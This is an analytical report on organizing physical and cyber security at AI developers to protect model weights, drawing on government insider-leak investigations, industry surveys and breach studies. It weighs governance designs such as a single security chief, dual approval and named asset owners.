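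The CIA's second organizational finding was that "seams in communication" between medical services, human resources, security, counterintelligence and line managers sometimes kept the agency from connecting warning signs about insiders. Merging physical and cyber security would close few of these gaps, because doctors, human resources staff and managers would still be outside the merged team.

The final versions of the tools were in a separate folder with stronger protection than the rest of the network. The task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder's contents. The folder was also harder to steal because it held several terabytes of data. Model weights are similar in size, so a developer that restricts access to them and limits outgoing data would have the same two advantages.

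It is not publicly known whether the CIA fixed the underlying problem. Many of the task force's recommendations are redacted, and the public excerpts came from the Justice Department after being used as evidence in a court case, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. In 2020, Wyden asked why the agency was still not following government best-practice advice, Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”* reported. His complaint is weaker evidence than an audit would be, but no public audit contradicts it.

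### Warnings under a single commander

A shared boss doesn't guarantee that warnings reach the people who can act on them. One colonel commanded the whole 102nd Intelligence Wing, where Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers. His job gave him valid access to both the building and the network, and he posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord.

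Investigators found that people in his unit had seen him taking notes on classified material and looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. Supervisors told him to stop. Some people in the unit kept the full details from security officials because they worried that the officials would overreact. If they had reported everything, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier.

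MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* says the inspector general concluded that Teixeira acted alone in disclosing the documents. The Air Force nevertheless disciplined 15 others, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that the Air Force also relieved the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission, which other units were still carrying out that December. Punishing people who stay silent may encourage others to report, but it could also make them more afraid of what a report will do to a colleague. Commanders can't easily measure which effect is larger, because they don't know about the warnings that go unreported.

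The wing is an imperfect counterexample because its commander had many duties besides security, while a CSO's whole job is to oversee physical and cyber protection. The inquiry also covered organizations outside the wing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*. But the people with the warnings were in the same chain of command as the wing's own security officials, and the warnings still didn't reach those officials.

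### How much can four failures prove?

Investigators study organizations after they fail, so these reports can't show how often divided organizations succeed. About a quarter of respondents to the ASIS Foundation's 2019 survey had merged physical and cyber security. If other organizations were similar and merging made no difference, about three in four failures would still happen where the teams were separate. Investigators could therefore report many failures at divided organizations even if the division did no harm.

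Investigators may also notice a division more easily than the lack of one. The contracts are an obvious explanation when two contractors fail to share information, but when two people under the same boss fail to share it, investigators are more likely to blame supervision or culture than the decision to give them one boss. Failures in unified organizations may therefore be more common than the reports suggest.

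Hindsight is also a problem for these investigations. Before the break-in, senior NNSA officials considered Y-12 one of their most innovative and best-performing sites. A review in May 2012 found that its systems were very likely to detect intruders, though the review covered only the alarms. The guards and cameras were already under separate contracts at the time. If an officer had looked out of the window when the first alarm sounded, the activists might not have reached the building, and few people would have questioned the contracts.

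The most convincing findings are therefore those recorded before the failure, when hindsight could not have shaped them. Inspectors had written about the undersized gun ports at Y-12 and the late notice of departures at Los Alamos well before the famous incidents at those sites. Los Alamos staff emailed their concerns about open computer ports months before the woman took the files.

### What carries over to an AI developer

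Several of the practical findings apply to AI developers with little change, but those that depend on government powers apply less well.

| Finding | How far it applies to an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Guards didn't know which cameras were broken (Y-12) | Fully; a list at each shift change would fix it |
| The badge office often heard late about departures (Los Alamos) | Fully, especially at a company with high turnover |
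| Managers left racks unlocked because the room was secure (Los Alamos) | Fully; technicians and contractors also work in server rooms |
| Operational units set their own security rules (CIA) | Fully, if research teams can exempt their systems from the company's rules |
| Overseers relied heavily on contractors' reports (Y-12) | Mostly at data centers that another company runs |
| Guards responded badly to a break-in (Y-12) | Partly; private guards have narrower powers and may have to wait for the police |
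| Colleagues kept warnings from security officials (Discord) | Mostly, though employees usually have a weaker duty to report |

The lack of security clearances matters because a clearance links physical access to network access. When the government withdraws a clearance, the person should lose access to both classified rooms and classified networks, so guards and system administrators act on the same decision. A company without clearances has to create that link itself, for example by having its personnel database cancel the person's badge and accounts together. Even a government clearance works only if someone withdraws it on time, and Los Alamos couldn't be sure it was doing that.

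A developer also can't fine a contractor $100,000 a day unless the contract allows it. It could copy the Air Force and take a research team off its work after a serious lapse, but that might delay its next model. The executive who has to approve the halt may be the one who most wants the model finished.

Unlike most company networks, classified networks are cut off from the internet. Taking the files at Los Alamos required a printer or a USB drive, so locks and searches were especially important there. Linwei Ding, by contrast, could upload Google's files to a personal account without carrying anything past a guard. The Los Alamos findings may become more relevant as AI developers isolate their most valuable systems, because a thief who can't send model weights out over a network will have to carry them out.

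## Do merged security teams suffer fewer breaches?

Nobody has shown that merged security teams suffer fewer breaches. Most managers who merged security functions say they are pleased they did, but no published study appears to compare breaches between organizations that put physical and cyber security under one leader and those that kept them separate. The closest studies cover other kinds of merging and centralizing, and their results conflict. There are also too few frontier AI developers to answer the question by comparing how many breaches each has had.

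### The 2019 survey and its 96 percent

The fullest evidence about merged teams is a 2019 survey by the ASIS Foundation, the research arm of a professional association for security managers. The foundation approached about 8,000 senior people in the United States, Europe and India, received 1,018 responses (555 of them complete), and interviewed 21 people by telephone.

The sponsor, AlertEnterprise, sells software that connects badge, personnel and computer systems, and in the report it calls convergence "our daily mission". That is a reason for caution, though the ASIS Foundation also printed long interviews with managers who opposed merging. The low response rate is probably a bigger problem. Only about one person in eight answered any of the questions, and managers who had merged their teams had more reason to reply. One of the report's co-authors recalls in ASIS International's *How Converged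 Are Corporate Security Functions?* that the research committee had expected far fewer merged teams, and that some of its members had hardly seen a true case.

The survey covered business continuity, the planning that keeps a company running through a disaster, as well as physical and cyber security.

| Functions merged | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Physical, cyber and business continuity | 19% |
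| Physical and cyber only | 5% |
| Physical and business continuity only | 21% |
| Cyber and business continuity only | 7% |
| None | 48% |

Of the organizations surveyed, 24 percent had merged physical and cyber security, and 52 percent had merged at least two of physical security, cyber security and disaster planning. The ASIS Foundation's main claim is that 96 percent of merged organizations reported positive results, but it counts all of the 52 percent as merged. More than half of those had not merged physical security with cyber security. A company that only moved its disaster planners into the same department as its guards would count towards the 96 percent if it reported positive results.

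The respondents were also judging a decision that they or their bosses had made. They chose up to three benefits from a list, most often better alignment with corporate goals (40 percent), better communication and cooperation (39 percent), and shared practices and goals (35 percent). Better communication could help where each team has part of the evidence, but nobody asked the respondents for breach counts, so their answers don't show whether breaches fell.

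Managers who had not merged their teams were just as enthusiastic. In the full report, 76 percent of merged organizations said that convergence strengthened security, and 78 percent of unmerged ones thought it would. If merging had produced obvious benefits, the people who had tried it should have been more positive. The similar figures suggest that the survey partly measured a common belief in the profession.

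Some companies had merged their teams and later separated them. The survey would not have counted these companies as merged, so it probably missed some of those least satisfied with merging.

Only about 28 of the 555 organizations (5 percent) had merged physical and cyber security alone, which makes them the closest group to this question. Of these, 76 percent reported stronger security overall and 12 percent, probably three or four people, reported weaker security. Among organizations that had merged all three functions, 2 percent reported weaker security.

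The ASIS Foundation's finding about leadership is more believable, partly because it doesn't favor the sponsor's product. The foundation concluded that in the most successful operations, the functions followed one strategy, shared information and had the support of senior executives, however they were organized. A vice president at an energy company said of any model that it "will not work unless you have strong leadership". This finding also rests on opinion, since the researchers had no independent measure of which operations were successful. Among organizations with a company-wide security leader, 83 percent of the merged ones thought that the leader made security more effective, as did 75 percent of the unmerged ones.

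### Did more companies merge after 2019?

Merged security teams probably suffer fewer breaches, but it is hard to tell how many of them merged physical and cyber security. The ASIS Foundation's *Security Convergence and Business Continuity* (2022) reports 2021 results from a second survey, which drew 1,092 responses from ASIS members in 90 countries, a response rate of 15.5 percent. ASIS International's *Convergence* (2022) reports that 29.3 percent had fully merged their functions, 31.2 percent had partly merged them and 39.5 percent had not. These appear to be the association's latest figures.

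The share of companies reporting at least a partial merger rose from 52 to 60 percent between 2019 and 2021. But most of the partial mergers combined physical security with business continuity and left out cyber security. In 2019 the researchers also recruited cyber and continuity specialists through outside groups, while in 2021 they surveyed only ASIS members, who work mainly in physical security. Small companies merge more often than large ones, so a higher proportion of small companies in the 2021 sample would also raise the share.

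Respondents were least positive about the effect of merging on cyber security. While 86 percent said merging strengthened security overall, only 73 percent said it strengthened cyber security, and almost a quarter expected no change there. An AI developer should take some account of this, because most of the controls on its model weights are digital.

### Universities that centralized their computing

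Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020) describes a study of breaches at 504 US colleges and universities over four years. Those where a central office made decisions about information technology (IT) had fewer breaches than those where departments decided for themselves. The difference was greatest at public universities and at institutions that did a lot of research or had many kinds of computer systems. Maryland Smith Research does not give the size of the effect.

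The researchers' explanation is that a single department can seldom afford a security specialist, while a central office can hire one for all of them. The central office can also warn other departments when it finds a weakness in one.

Like the CIA's investigation of its stolen hacking tools, this explanation supports giving the CISO authority over all of a developer's computers. It applies poorly to merging the cyber team with the guards, because putting guards and network analysts in one department doesn't add a specialist of either kind. The part about warnings applies better, since a guard who finds a strange device in one office can help the cyber team look for others, but the teams need only a shared channel for that.

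An earlier version of the study, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), also found fewer breaches at universities that outsourced their security, after correcting for differences between universities that chose to outsource and those that didn't. An outsourced team reports to another company, so outsourcing is the opposite of merging teams within one organization. Access to specialists could explain both results.

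### Hospitals that merged

The evidence from hospital mergers is less encouraging. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) used legally required breach reports to study US hospital mergers from 2010 to 2022. It compared hospitals within a year of closing a deal, before or after, with hospitals whose deals were at least two years away. Because the second group also had mergers ahead of them, this comparison is fairer than one with hospitals that never merged.

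The chance of a breach in the two-year window was about 3 percent for the comparison group and 6 percent for the merging hospitals. Hacking caused most of the increase, with the chance of a hacking breach rising from 0.52 percent to 2.6 percent. Breaches caused by insiders rose by around 30 percent from a base of 2.7 percent, but the figures varied too much to rule out chance.

Clement then found that a merger raised the chance of a hacking breach by 1.98 percentage points in the year before the deal closed and 1.62 points in the year after. The hospitals could not have begun to combine their systems before closing, so Clement attributes the earlier increase to hackers reading the news. A company that reorganizes its own security department doesn't normally announce it, so it would avoid most of this effect.

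The second year's increase is more relevant because Clement attributes it to joining two incompatible computer systems. Security teams can merge without joining systems, but they usually merge to connect the badge database, personnel records and network accounts. Each new connection gives attackers another route, and staff may at first be unsure who looks after it. In the 2019 ASIS survey, 29 percent of merged organizations reported confusion over roles and responsibilities. The hospital study suggests keeping the old controls running until the new ones work, though it doesn't show that merging security teams causes breaches.

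### Executives, committees and reporting lines

A third group of studies concerns who is in charge. *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (McNeil, 2014), a trade article copied to a mailing list, cites a survey of more than 9,000 respondents by the consultancy PwC and two magazines. Organizations whose CISO reported to the chief information officer, who runs IT, had 14 percent more downtime from security incidents and 46 percent higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive.

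It makes sense for the CISO to be independent of the IT department, whose head may put a deadline ahead of a security fix. But the figures are simple survey averages, and company size could explain them. At a small company, the CISO may report to the chief executive because there is nobody in between, and a small company has less to lose. McNeil quotes one expert who saw "zero real-world correlation" between this reporting line and security. The figures also don't show whether the CISO should run the guards.

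Academic studies have used public breach reports and controlled for differences such as company size. *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status* (Kwon, Rees and Wang) examined breaches at US public companies from 2003 to 2008. *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) used 127 breaches in 9,633 firm-years between 2005 and 2013 (a firm-year is one company observed for one year). The percentages and multiples in the table come from converting the studies' statistical coefficients into odds.

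| Study | Feature of the company | Odds of a reported breach |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | An IT executive in top management | 31% lower |
| Haislip and colleagues | A technology committee on the board | 2.9 times as high |
| Haislip and colleagues | A chief executive with IT expertise | 1.7 times as high |
| Haislip and colleagues | A chief financial officer with IT expertise | 54% lower |

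The margin of error on the first estimate is wide enough that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54 percent lower to 6 percent higher. The published version, *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, by Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, found an association in the same direction. It is reasonable to think that a security chief with access to top management does some good, but that supports making the CISO more senior, which a company can do without changing who runs the guards.

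The second and third rows link expertise at the top to more reported breaches. Haislip and colleagues think this is because these companies detect and report more of their breaches, but they concede that they can't rule out that the expertise makes things worse. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, a later study with data up to 2017, found that companies whose chief executive had IT expertise had fewer breaches. Because a few more years of data can reverse the result, it is a poor basis for reorganizing a company.

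Haislip and colleagues also found that no company reported a breach in a year when it had both a technology committee and an IT expert as chief executive or chief financial officer. They take this as some evidence that the combination prevents breaches, but there were at most 40 such firm-years. At the sample's average breach rate of 1.3 percent, 40 firm-years would produce about half a breach, so finding none would be unsurprising even if the combination had no effect.

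### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Companies often reorganize because something has gone wrong. The ASIS Foundation found that most organizations keep their existing structure until a "triggering event" or an order from the top. For example, the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline suffered a ransomware attack in 2021, and one of the researchers on the second survey told ASIS International that the company was afterward "fighting to merge" its physical security with the rest.

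If companies merge their security teams because of a breach, a comparison across companies will make merging look harmful, because the merged group includes the companies that already had the worst problems. A before-and-after comparison will make merging look helpful instead. Suppose that every company has a 10 percent chance of a breach each year and merges its teams right after having one. All of the merged companies had a breach in the year before merging, and only a tenth will have one in the year after, so breaches would fall by 90 percent even if merging had no effect.

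In *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank's results depend on the method. In a simple comparison across 70,606 firm-years and 1,080 breaches, most kinds of special board oversight were associated with more breaches, which Frank attributes to companies adding oversight after an incident. When Frank adjusted for each company's lasting characteristics, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* similarly reports that companies that have had a breach are more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committee's charter.

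Some companies respond to a breach by keeping the teams apart. After a major breach, a retailer in the 2019 survey expanded its cyber team from dozens of people to hundreds, and its leaders thought a separate team would protect customers' data best. So a researcher can't correct for the effect of breaches on team structure just by assuming that companies merge their teams after one.

Merged teams may also detect a larger share of their breaches, so they could report more breaches than separate teams even if they suffer fewer. Suppose that separate teams suffer breaches in 10 percent of years and detect half of them, while merged teams suffer breaches in 7 percent of years and detect nine-tenths. The separate teams would then report a rate of 5 percent and the merged teams 6.3 percent.

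The type of company also affects the comparison. In the 2019 survey, 30 percent of utilities had merged all three functions, compared with 19 percent of technology companies and 11 percent of healthcare organizations. Wang (2021), in *Three Essays on Organizational Determinants of Data Breach Risk*, found that companies quicker to adopt new IT have a higher risk of breaches. A difference in breaches between a merged electricity company and an unmerged AI developer would therefore mostly reflect their industries, not how they organize their security teams.

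Formally merged teams may still work separately. A security chief at an energy company told the ASIS Foundation that his firm had merged its teams ten years earlier, but that they had kept working separately until a new CISO arrived a few months before the interview. In a survey, that company would have counted as merged for the whole decade.

### How many companies would a proper test need?

Breaches are rare enough that even a perfectly fair comparison would need a very large sample. Suppose that separate teams have a breach in 10 percent of years and that merging really does reduce this to 7 percent. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing one where none exists. The number of organization-years needed in each group is roughly:

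n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false finding, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.10 and 0.07, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1551 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,353 per group. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,355. At that size, the merged group would have about 95 breaches and the separate group about 136.

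| What merging really does to the yearly breach rate | Organization-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Cuts it from 10% to 5% | 435 |
| Cuts it from 10% to 7% | 1,355 |
| Cuts it from 10% to 7%, but one merger in five is in name only | about 2,190 |
| Cuts it from 1.5% to 1.05% | about 9,760 |

The last row may be the most realistic for breaches that become public, since the companies in Frank's data had them in about 1.5 percent of years. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a breach. Wang cites an industry estimate of a 29.6 percent chance of a breach within two years. Per year, that is about ten times the rate in Frank's data.

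If there were six frontier developers, three with merged teams and three without, each group would need about 450 years to accumulate 1,355 organization-years. Even a record with no breaches would be weak evidence for a long time, because three developers that each had a 10 percent yearly risk would have about a one-in-five chance of going five years without a breach by luck alone.

A study of ordinary companies is more realistic. About 133 of the complete responses to the 2019 survey came from organizations with merged physical and cyber teams, if the survey's percentages apply to complete responses. Following those organizations and an equal number of unmerged ones for ten years would almost be enough. In practice the study would take longer, because ten years of data from one company are less informative than one year from each of ten companies.

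Such a study would still be only indirect evidence about AI developers. Most of these breach records concern personal data such as patient files and customer accounts. They probably wouldn't include the recorder allegedly planted in OpenAI's conference room or a quiet theft of model weights.

### What a developer could measure instead

A developer can learn more from events that happen often or that it can stage. The ASIS Foundation recommended in 2022 that companies use metrics, surveys and audits to check whether merging security teams works.

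One option is to test both teams together with a red team, a group of testers whom a company hires to attack it. The testers might enter an office posing as couriers, plug a harmless computer into a meeting-room socket and try to reach a decoy file. They would record how far they got and who noticed. A test of only the doors or only the network would not cover the step where the cyber team has to send someone to find the device.

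Detecting a merger's effect takes far fewer observations with exercises than with breaches because testers can succeed often. If they reached the file in half of the exercises before a merger and a fifth afterward, about 39 exercises in each period would be enough to detect the change. Three developers that each ran one exercise a month could complete these in the 13 months before their mergers and the 13 months after.

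Some of OpenAI's contract guards are armed, so a few people on duty have to know about the test, and the testers must carry written permission. Staff will learn to expect couriers, so the method and the office should vary. Other improvements, such as new turnstiles, could also raise the score, so developers that don't merge their teams should run the same exercises over the same period for comparison.

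A second measure is the time from the first signal in either team's records to a response that covers both the building and the network. At Google, 27 days passed between Linwei Ding's upload from China and the day the company cut off his access. *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) uses a similar measure. Its preliminary results show that public companies with a technology committee on the board identify breaches faster.

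Response times from real incidents leave out any incident that nobody found, and people may disagree afterward about which signal came first. Exercises avoid both problems because the testers know when they started. The developer should count an exercise that nobody noticed as a failure rather than leave it out of the average.

Employee departures are easier to measure. If 15 percent of a developer's 5,000 employees leave each year, it can compare when it canceled the badge and when it closed the accounts of 750 people a year. If the typical gap falls from two days to an hour after a merger, a few months of records will show it. The gap shows whether the company can end both kinds of access at once, though it doesn't measure theft. Tracking it would also have exposed the late notices to the badge office at Los Alamos.

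A developer with many offices could merge the teams at a few offices at a time, in random order, and use the offices still waiting as the comparison. The random order would keep the developer from starting with offices that had just had an incident. Clement's hospital study similarly used later mergers as a comparison, but their order wasn't random. This method wouldn't work for a change that has to happen everywhere at once, such as appointing one executive over both teams.

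Any of these tests should include a third group, teams that have separate leaders but work closely together. In the 2019 survey, about half of respondents said their physical and cyber teams dealt with each other only when they had to. The other half said their teams worked together in some way. At one e-commerce company, the two teams report to different executives but audit the data centers jointly, and the head of physical security thinks merging them would weaken security. If teams like these did as well as merged ones in the exercises, the benefit would probably come from working together, not from having the same boss.

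## How should an AI developer assign authority over weights and compute?

A developer should decide who may act in particular emergencies before deciding who reports to whom. Someone on duty needs the power to cut off a person's access to the building and the network at the same time, and copying model weights should require two people. A developer can arrange this under one security chief or two, and no law or official guide specifies which to choose.

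There are four main designs. One puts the physical and cyber security teams under a single chief. The other three keep separate leaders and add a joint unit for insider risk, a named owner for each critical asset, or a rule that both teams must approve sensitive actions.

### One chief over both teams

In this design, the heads of physical and cyber security report to a chief security officer (CSO) in charge of all security, who settles their disputes and divides one budget between them. Amazon works this way. Its CSO, Steve Schmidt, leads information security, physical security, security engineering and regulatory programs, according to his conference biography (HumanX, *Steve Schmidt*). Schmidt was a senior executive at the FBI and then spent 12 years as CISO of Amazon's cloud business.

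In AWS's *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* (2025), an interview by a colleague, Schmidt explained why the job covers both kinds of security. He said that as companies have become better at protecting their networks, spies have gone back to using people to get information. The cyber team may not be interested in an intruder in a lobby, but it should be interested in one in a closet full of network switches. Schmidt therefore pays most attention to handoffs between the two teams.

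He went further in SiliconANGLE's *The cybersecurity workforce is shifting* (2025), part of the site's sponsored coverage of an Amazon event, saying that digital security hardly matters once someone has physical access to your laptop. This is roughly true of a running AI server, which holds unencrypted weights in memory, but too strong for an encrypted laptop that is switched off.

Schmidt was describing his own job, and he gave no figures showing that the arrangement reduced incidents at Amazon. He also didn't suggest that a shared boss is enough, as Amazon had to build tools and procedures for passing information between the teams without giving either too much data. In early 2025, he thought that only experienced people could recognize when two events that looked harmless separately mattered together. AI models can probably do more of that work now.

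Amazon's structure is also only partly an example of a single chief, because each of its businesses has its own CISO, whom Schmidt calls a "single threaded owner", meaning someone with only one job. He holds them all to common measures, such as a monthly review of how well each business fixes software flaws. An AI developer with one main business would need fewer CISOs, but it could similarly make looking after the weights one person's only job.

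### Objections to a single chief

The most common objection is that few people know both fields. A vice president at a US technology company told the ASIS Foundation for its 2019 survey that "there is no single skill set for all" and that the company would keep separate leaders until the profession produced one. Among organizations that had merged security functions, 36 percent named different cultures and skills as a challenge.

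A chief doesn't have to do both jobs, though, only know enough to tell when either team head is wrong. Some organizations told the foundation that they had found such people among former military security staff. Schmidt's career suggests that they exist but are rare. A developer that can't find one may be better off with two good specialists than with a chief who defers to one team and neglects the other.

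That neglect is the second objection. Schmidt reports to Amazon's board on software flaws at every meeting and calls fixing them the most important security control that anyone operates. He may be right about Amazon, but a board that sees software figures at every meeting and physical security figures only occasionally will tend to ask about software. At an AI developer, an event like the April attack on OpenAI's headquarters could also have the opposite effect and shift the board's attention to physical security.

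In the 2019 survey, merged organizations were slightly less likely than unmerged ones to have growing budgets for cyber security (49 percent versus 58 percent) and physical security (24 percent versus 28 percent), so the survey doesn't show one team gaining at the other's expense. Merged teams may need less money, although only 7 percent of merged organizations named lower costs as a main benefit. They may also have one executive asking for money instead of two. The figures are only rough evidence, since many of these mergers left out cyber security.

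Supporters of a single chief can point out that separate teams also compete for money, and that the choice between them then falls to a chief executive with less time and knowledge than a security chief would have. But the chief executive at least hears both sides. A developer with a single chief could still have both sides heard by letting each team head report directly to the board. A board committee that deals only with security, like Amazon's, would be well suited to receive these reports.

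The third objection is the most serious for model weights. If one person can give orders to the guards, the network analysts and the insider-risk investigators, someone who bribes, blackmails or impersonates that person may be able to defeat every control. The insider-risk team would also be investigating its own boss.

The usual reply is that a security chief can manage people without having access to systems, so the chief's account and badge shouldn't give access to the weights or the server room. This helps against a stolen password, but it helps less against a corrupt chief, who could still pressure two subordinates into approving a request. At least one approver should therefore report to someone outside the security department, and investigators should be able to take a case about the chief to the general counsel or the board. These exceptions weaken the single line of command that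 made the design attractive.

### Three designs with separate leaders

A joint insider-risk unit draws staff from the physical and cyber security teams, usually with people from human resources and legal. The unit has access to both badge records and network logs, while each team keeps its own leader. An insider-threat order from the US Department of Energy sets up a more elaborate version, with a senior official appointed by the energy secretary, a steering committee of senior leaders and an office to manage the program.

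The unit costs relatively little, and it deals directly with cases in which each team has half the evidence. It may lack the power to act on what it finds, because one team controls accounts and the other controls badges. It also covers only insiders. Guards and analysts may think of suspicious colleagues as the unit's problem and report less of what they notice.

The named-owner design makes one executive responsible for the weights wherever they are, and another for compute. The owner of the weights would keep a list of every copy, decide who may use each one and answer for any loss, whether the theft was physical or over a network. This closes asset seams such as the unchecked back of a server. It also gives that executive a reason to reduce the number of people with access. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after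 the OpenAI recorder case, researchers called for tighter limits on what AI companies' employees can access.

This design is weak wherever the list is incomplete. The recorder, for example, was allegedly meant to capture speech in a conference room, which is neither weights nor compute. The owner also depends on guards and analysts who work for other people. If the owner runs research or products, security competes with their main job. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne. He is only one former employee, but any company racing its competitors has the incentive he describes.

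The dual-approval design requires someone from each team to approve certain actions. It extends the two-person control that RAND and the draft SL5 standard recommend for sensitive work, which allows both people to come from the same department. Choosing approvers from different teams makes it harder for a single boss or friendship to influence both.

The physical and cyber approvers need to answer different questions, or one will defer to the other. A physical security manager can judge whether a copy of the weights is going to a guarded room and whether anyone expects the courier, but not whether a researcher needs the copy for an experiment. The cyber approver can check the destination machine, the encryption and the account that made the request.

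Two approvers stop more bad requests when they judge independently. Suppose each would wrongly pass one bad request in ten. If their judgments are independent, one bad request in 100 gets past both. If the second approver copies the first one's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, about one in 18 does.

The rule is also expensive to staff around the clock. Schmidt estimates that keeping one engineer on call takes about seven people, allowing for leave and holidays. On that estimate, keeping an approver from each team on call would take about 14 people. The named-owner design has a similar problem, since the owner of the weights would need several deputies with the same powers, and an attacker would have reason to bribe any of them.

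### Six events under each design

The designs differ most in who makes the decision when something happens.

| Event | Single chief | Joint insider-risk unit | Owner for each asset | Both teams approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dismissal | The chief's duty officer | The unit picks the moment, then asks each team to act | The owner for access to weights; the two teams for everything else | Both teams, so one absence leaves access open |
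| A lost badge | Duty officer or control room | Physical team | Physical team | Physical team, if the rule exempts it |
| An unknown device | Duty officer | The unit, if it suspects an insider | The owner if the device is near weights or compute; otherwise unclear | Both teams |
| A request to copy weights | Whoever the chief appoints, possibly one person | Cyber team | Owner of the weights | One person from each team |
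| A contractor at a server room | Duty officer or site manager | Physical team or site operator | Owner of compute | One person from each team |
| A threat to a site | The chief | Unclear, if no insider is involved | Owner of compute for the machines; unclear for people | Both teams, which is too slow |

A single chief works well when both teams must act quickly, as when an employee is dismissed. This arrangement works worst for requests to copy weights, unless the chief adds a second approver. Dual approval suits copying, where an hour's delay usually does little harm, but it could be dangerous when a building is on fire.

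The unknown device is harder because the cyber team might want to disconnect it at once, while investigators might want to leave it and see who comes back. OpenAI seems to have managed this well in the recorder case. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that a team that looks for hidden surveillance equipment found the recorder during a routine sweep, but elsewhere it credits OpenAI's models with the find. The sweep is the more plausible account, because the company said only that its models helped it understand and trace the device.

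A sweep team searches rooms for electronics, so it can easily end up as neither department's responsibility. What the team does when it finds a device should not depend on which department pays for it. People outside both teams also need instructions for what to do with an unknown device. If a cleaner had found the recorder and thrown it away, OpenAI might never have identified a suspect.

Under any of the designs, if another company runs the building and employs the guard, the developer's contract with that company also has to name the person it must call about the contractor's visit and give that person the authority to refuse entry.

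### One person to stop, two to permit

A developer could use different designs across the six events, letting either team stop an action alone but requiring two people to permit the most sensitive actions. Suppose each team's duty officer answers within ten minutes 90 percent of the time, and their absences are unrelated. If either officer can suspend an employee's access, someone will do so within ten minutes 99 percent of the time. If both must agree, the figure falls to 81 percent.

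The following assignment works with one chief or with two.

| Event | Who detects it | Who decides | Who can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dismissal | Human resources, which knows in advance | Human resources sets the time; one duty officer cancels the badge and accounts together | Either team can cut off access early; restoring it takes two people |
| A lost badge | The employee, or a guard who sees a stranger with it | Physical control room | The control room cancels the badge; the cyber team can suspend the account if someone has used the badge since |
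| An unknown device | A sweep, an employee or a network alert | One duty officer, after hearing from both teams | Either team can isolate the device, but only the duty officer can have it removed |
| A request to copy weights | The storage system, which holds the request | The owner of the weights and an approver with a different boss | Either approver |
| A contractor at a server room | The site's guard or badge system | The owner of compute, by issuing a work order | The guard or the escort |
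| A threat to a site | Guards, police or staff who track threats | The senior guard on evacuation; the owner of compute on shutting down; two named people on erasing weights | Anyone can raise the alarm; either of the two can block erasure |

Erasing weights is an exception to the rule that one person can stop an activity, because erasure is permanent if the site holds the only copy. Cutting off an employee's access by mistake is embarrassing but reversible. A malicious or careless duty officer could still cause trouble by suspending many accounts at once during an attack, so the system should let one person suspend a few accounts but require two people to suspend a whole team's.

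The table also doesn't settle what happens if the owner of compute wants to keep the machines running during a threat that the senior guard considers serious. The guard should have the final decision about people, and the owner about machines. But a technician may be needed in the building to shut the machines down safely, and the developer has to decide in advance that the technician leaves even then.

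### Do any outside rules require a reporting line?

None of the main rules and guides specifies whom a commercial AI developer's CISO or head of physical security must report to. The most directly relevant document, CISA's *Cybersecurity and Physical Security Convergence Action Guide*, is a voluntary "informational guide" with a flexible framework and case studies. The Interagency Security Committee's *Security Convergence* (2022) recommends integration more strongly, but it is best-practice advice for US federal departments and agencies.

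The US rule for contractors that handle classified information is binding and much more specific about people. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the version current in July 2026, the senior manager of a cleared company must appoint in writing a facility security officer, who directs the protection of classified information, and an official to run the insider-threat program. NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, a summary for the nuclear industry, adds that the insider-threat official must be a US citizen, an employee and a senior official of the company. If the company processes classified information on its own computers, it also needs a manager responsible for the security of those computers.

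The same employee may hold several of these posts, or a different person may hold each. But if the insider-threat official isn't also the facility security officer, the facility security officer must be an integral part of the insider-threat program. The senior manager can't delegate accountability for the facility to a subordinate and must certify each year that the company has inspected itself. The rule applies to an AI developer only if it holds or has access to classified information, and the rule protects that information, so it wouldn't normally cover the weights of a commercial model. A developer outside the rule could still adopt most of its requirements quickly.

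The European Union comes closer to regulating how AI developers are organized. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Developers may prove compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But the act is binding, and the Commission was due to gain powers to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026.

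ASIS read the chapter as covering cyber security, physical security and insider risk together. The code's measures do span cyber and physical security, which separate teams usually handle. Signatories should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, limit entry to data centers, and inspect those sites for unauthorized people and devices. They should also use red teams to test both network and physical access. A signatory that replaces one of the listed measures has to explain how its alternative achieves the same objective.

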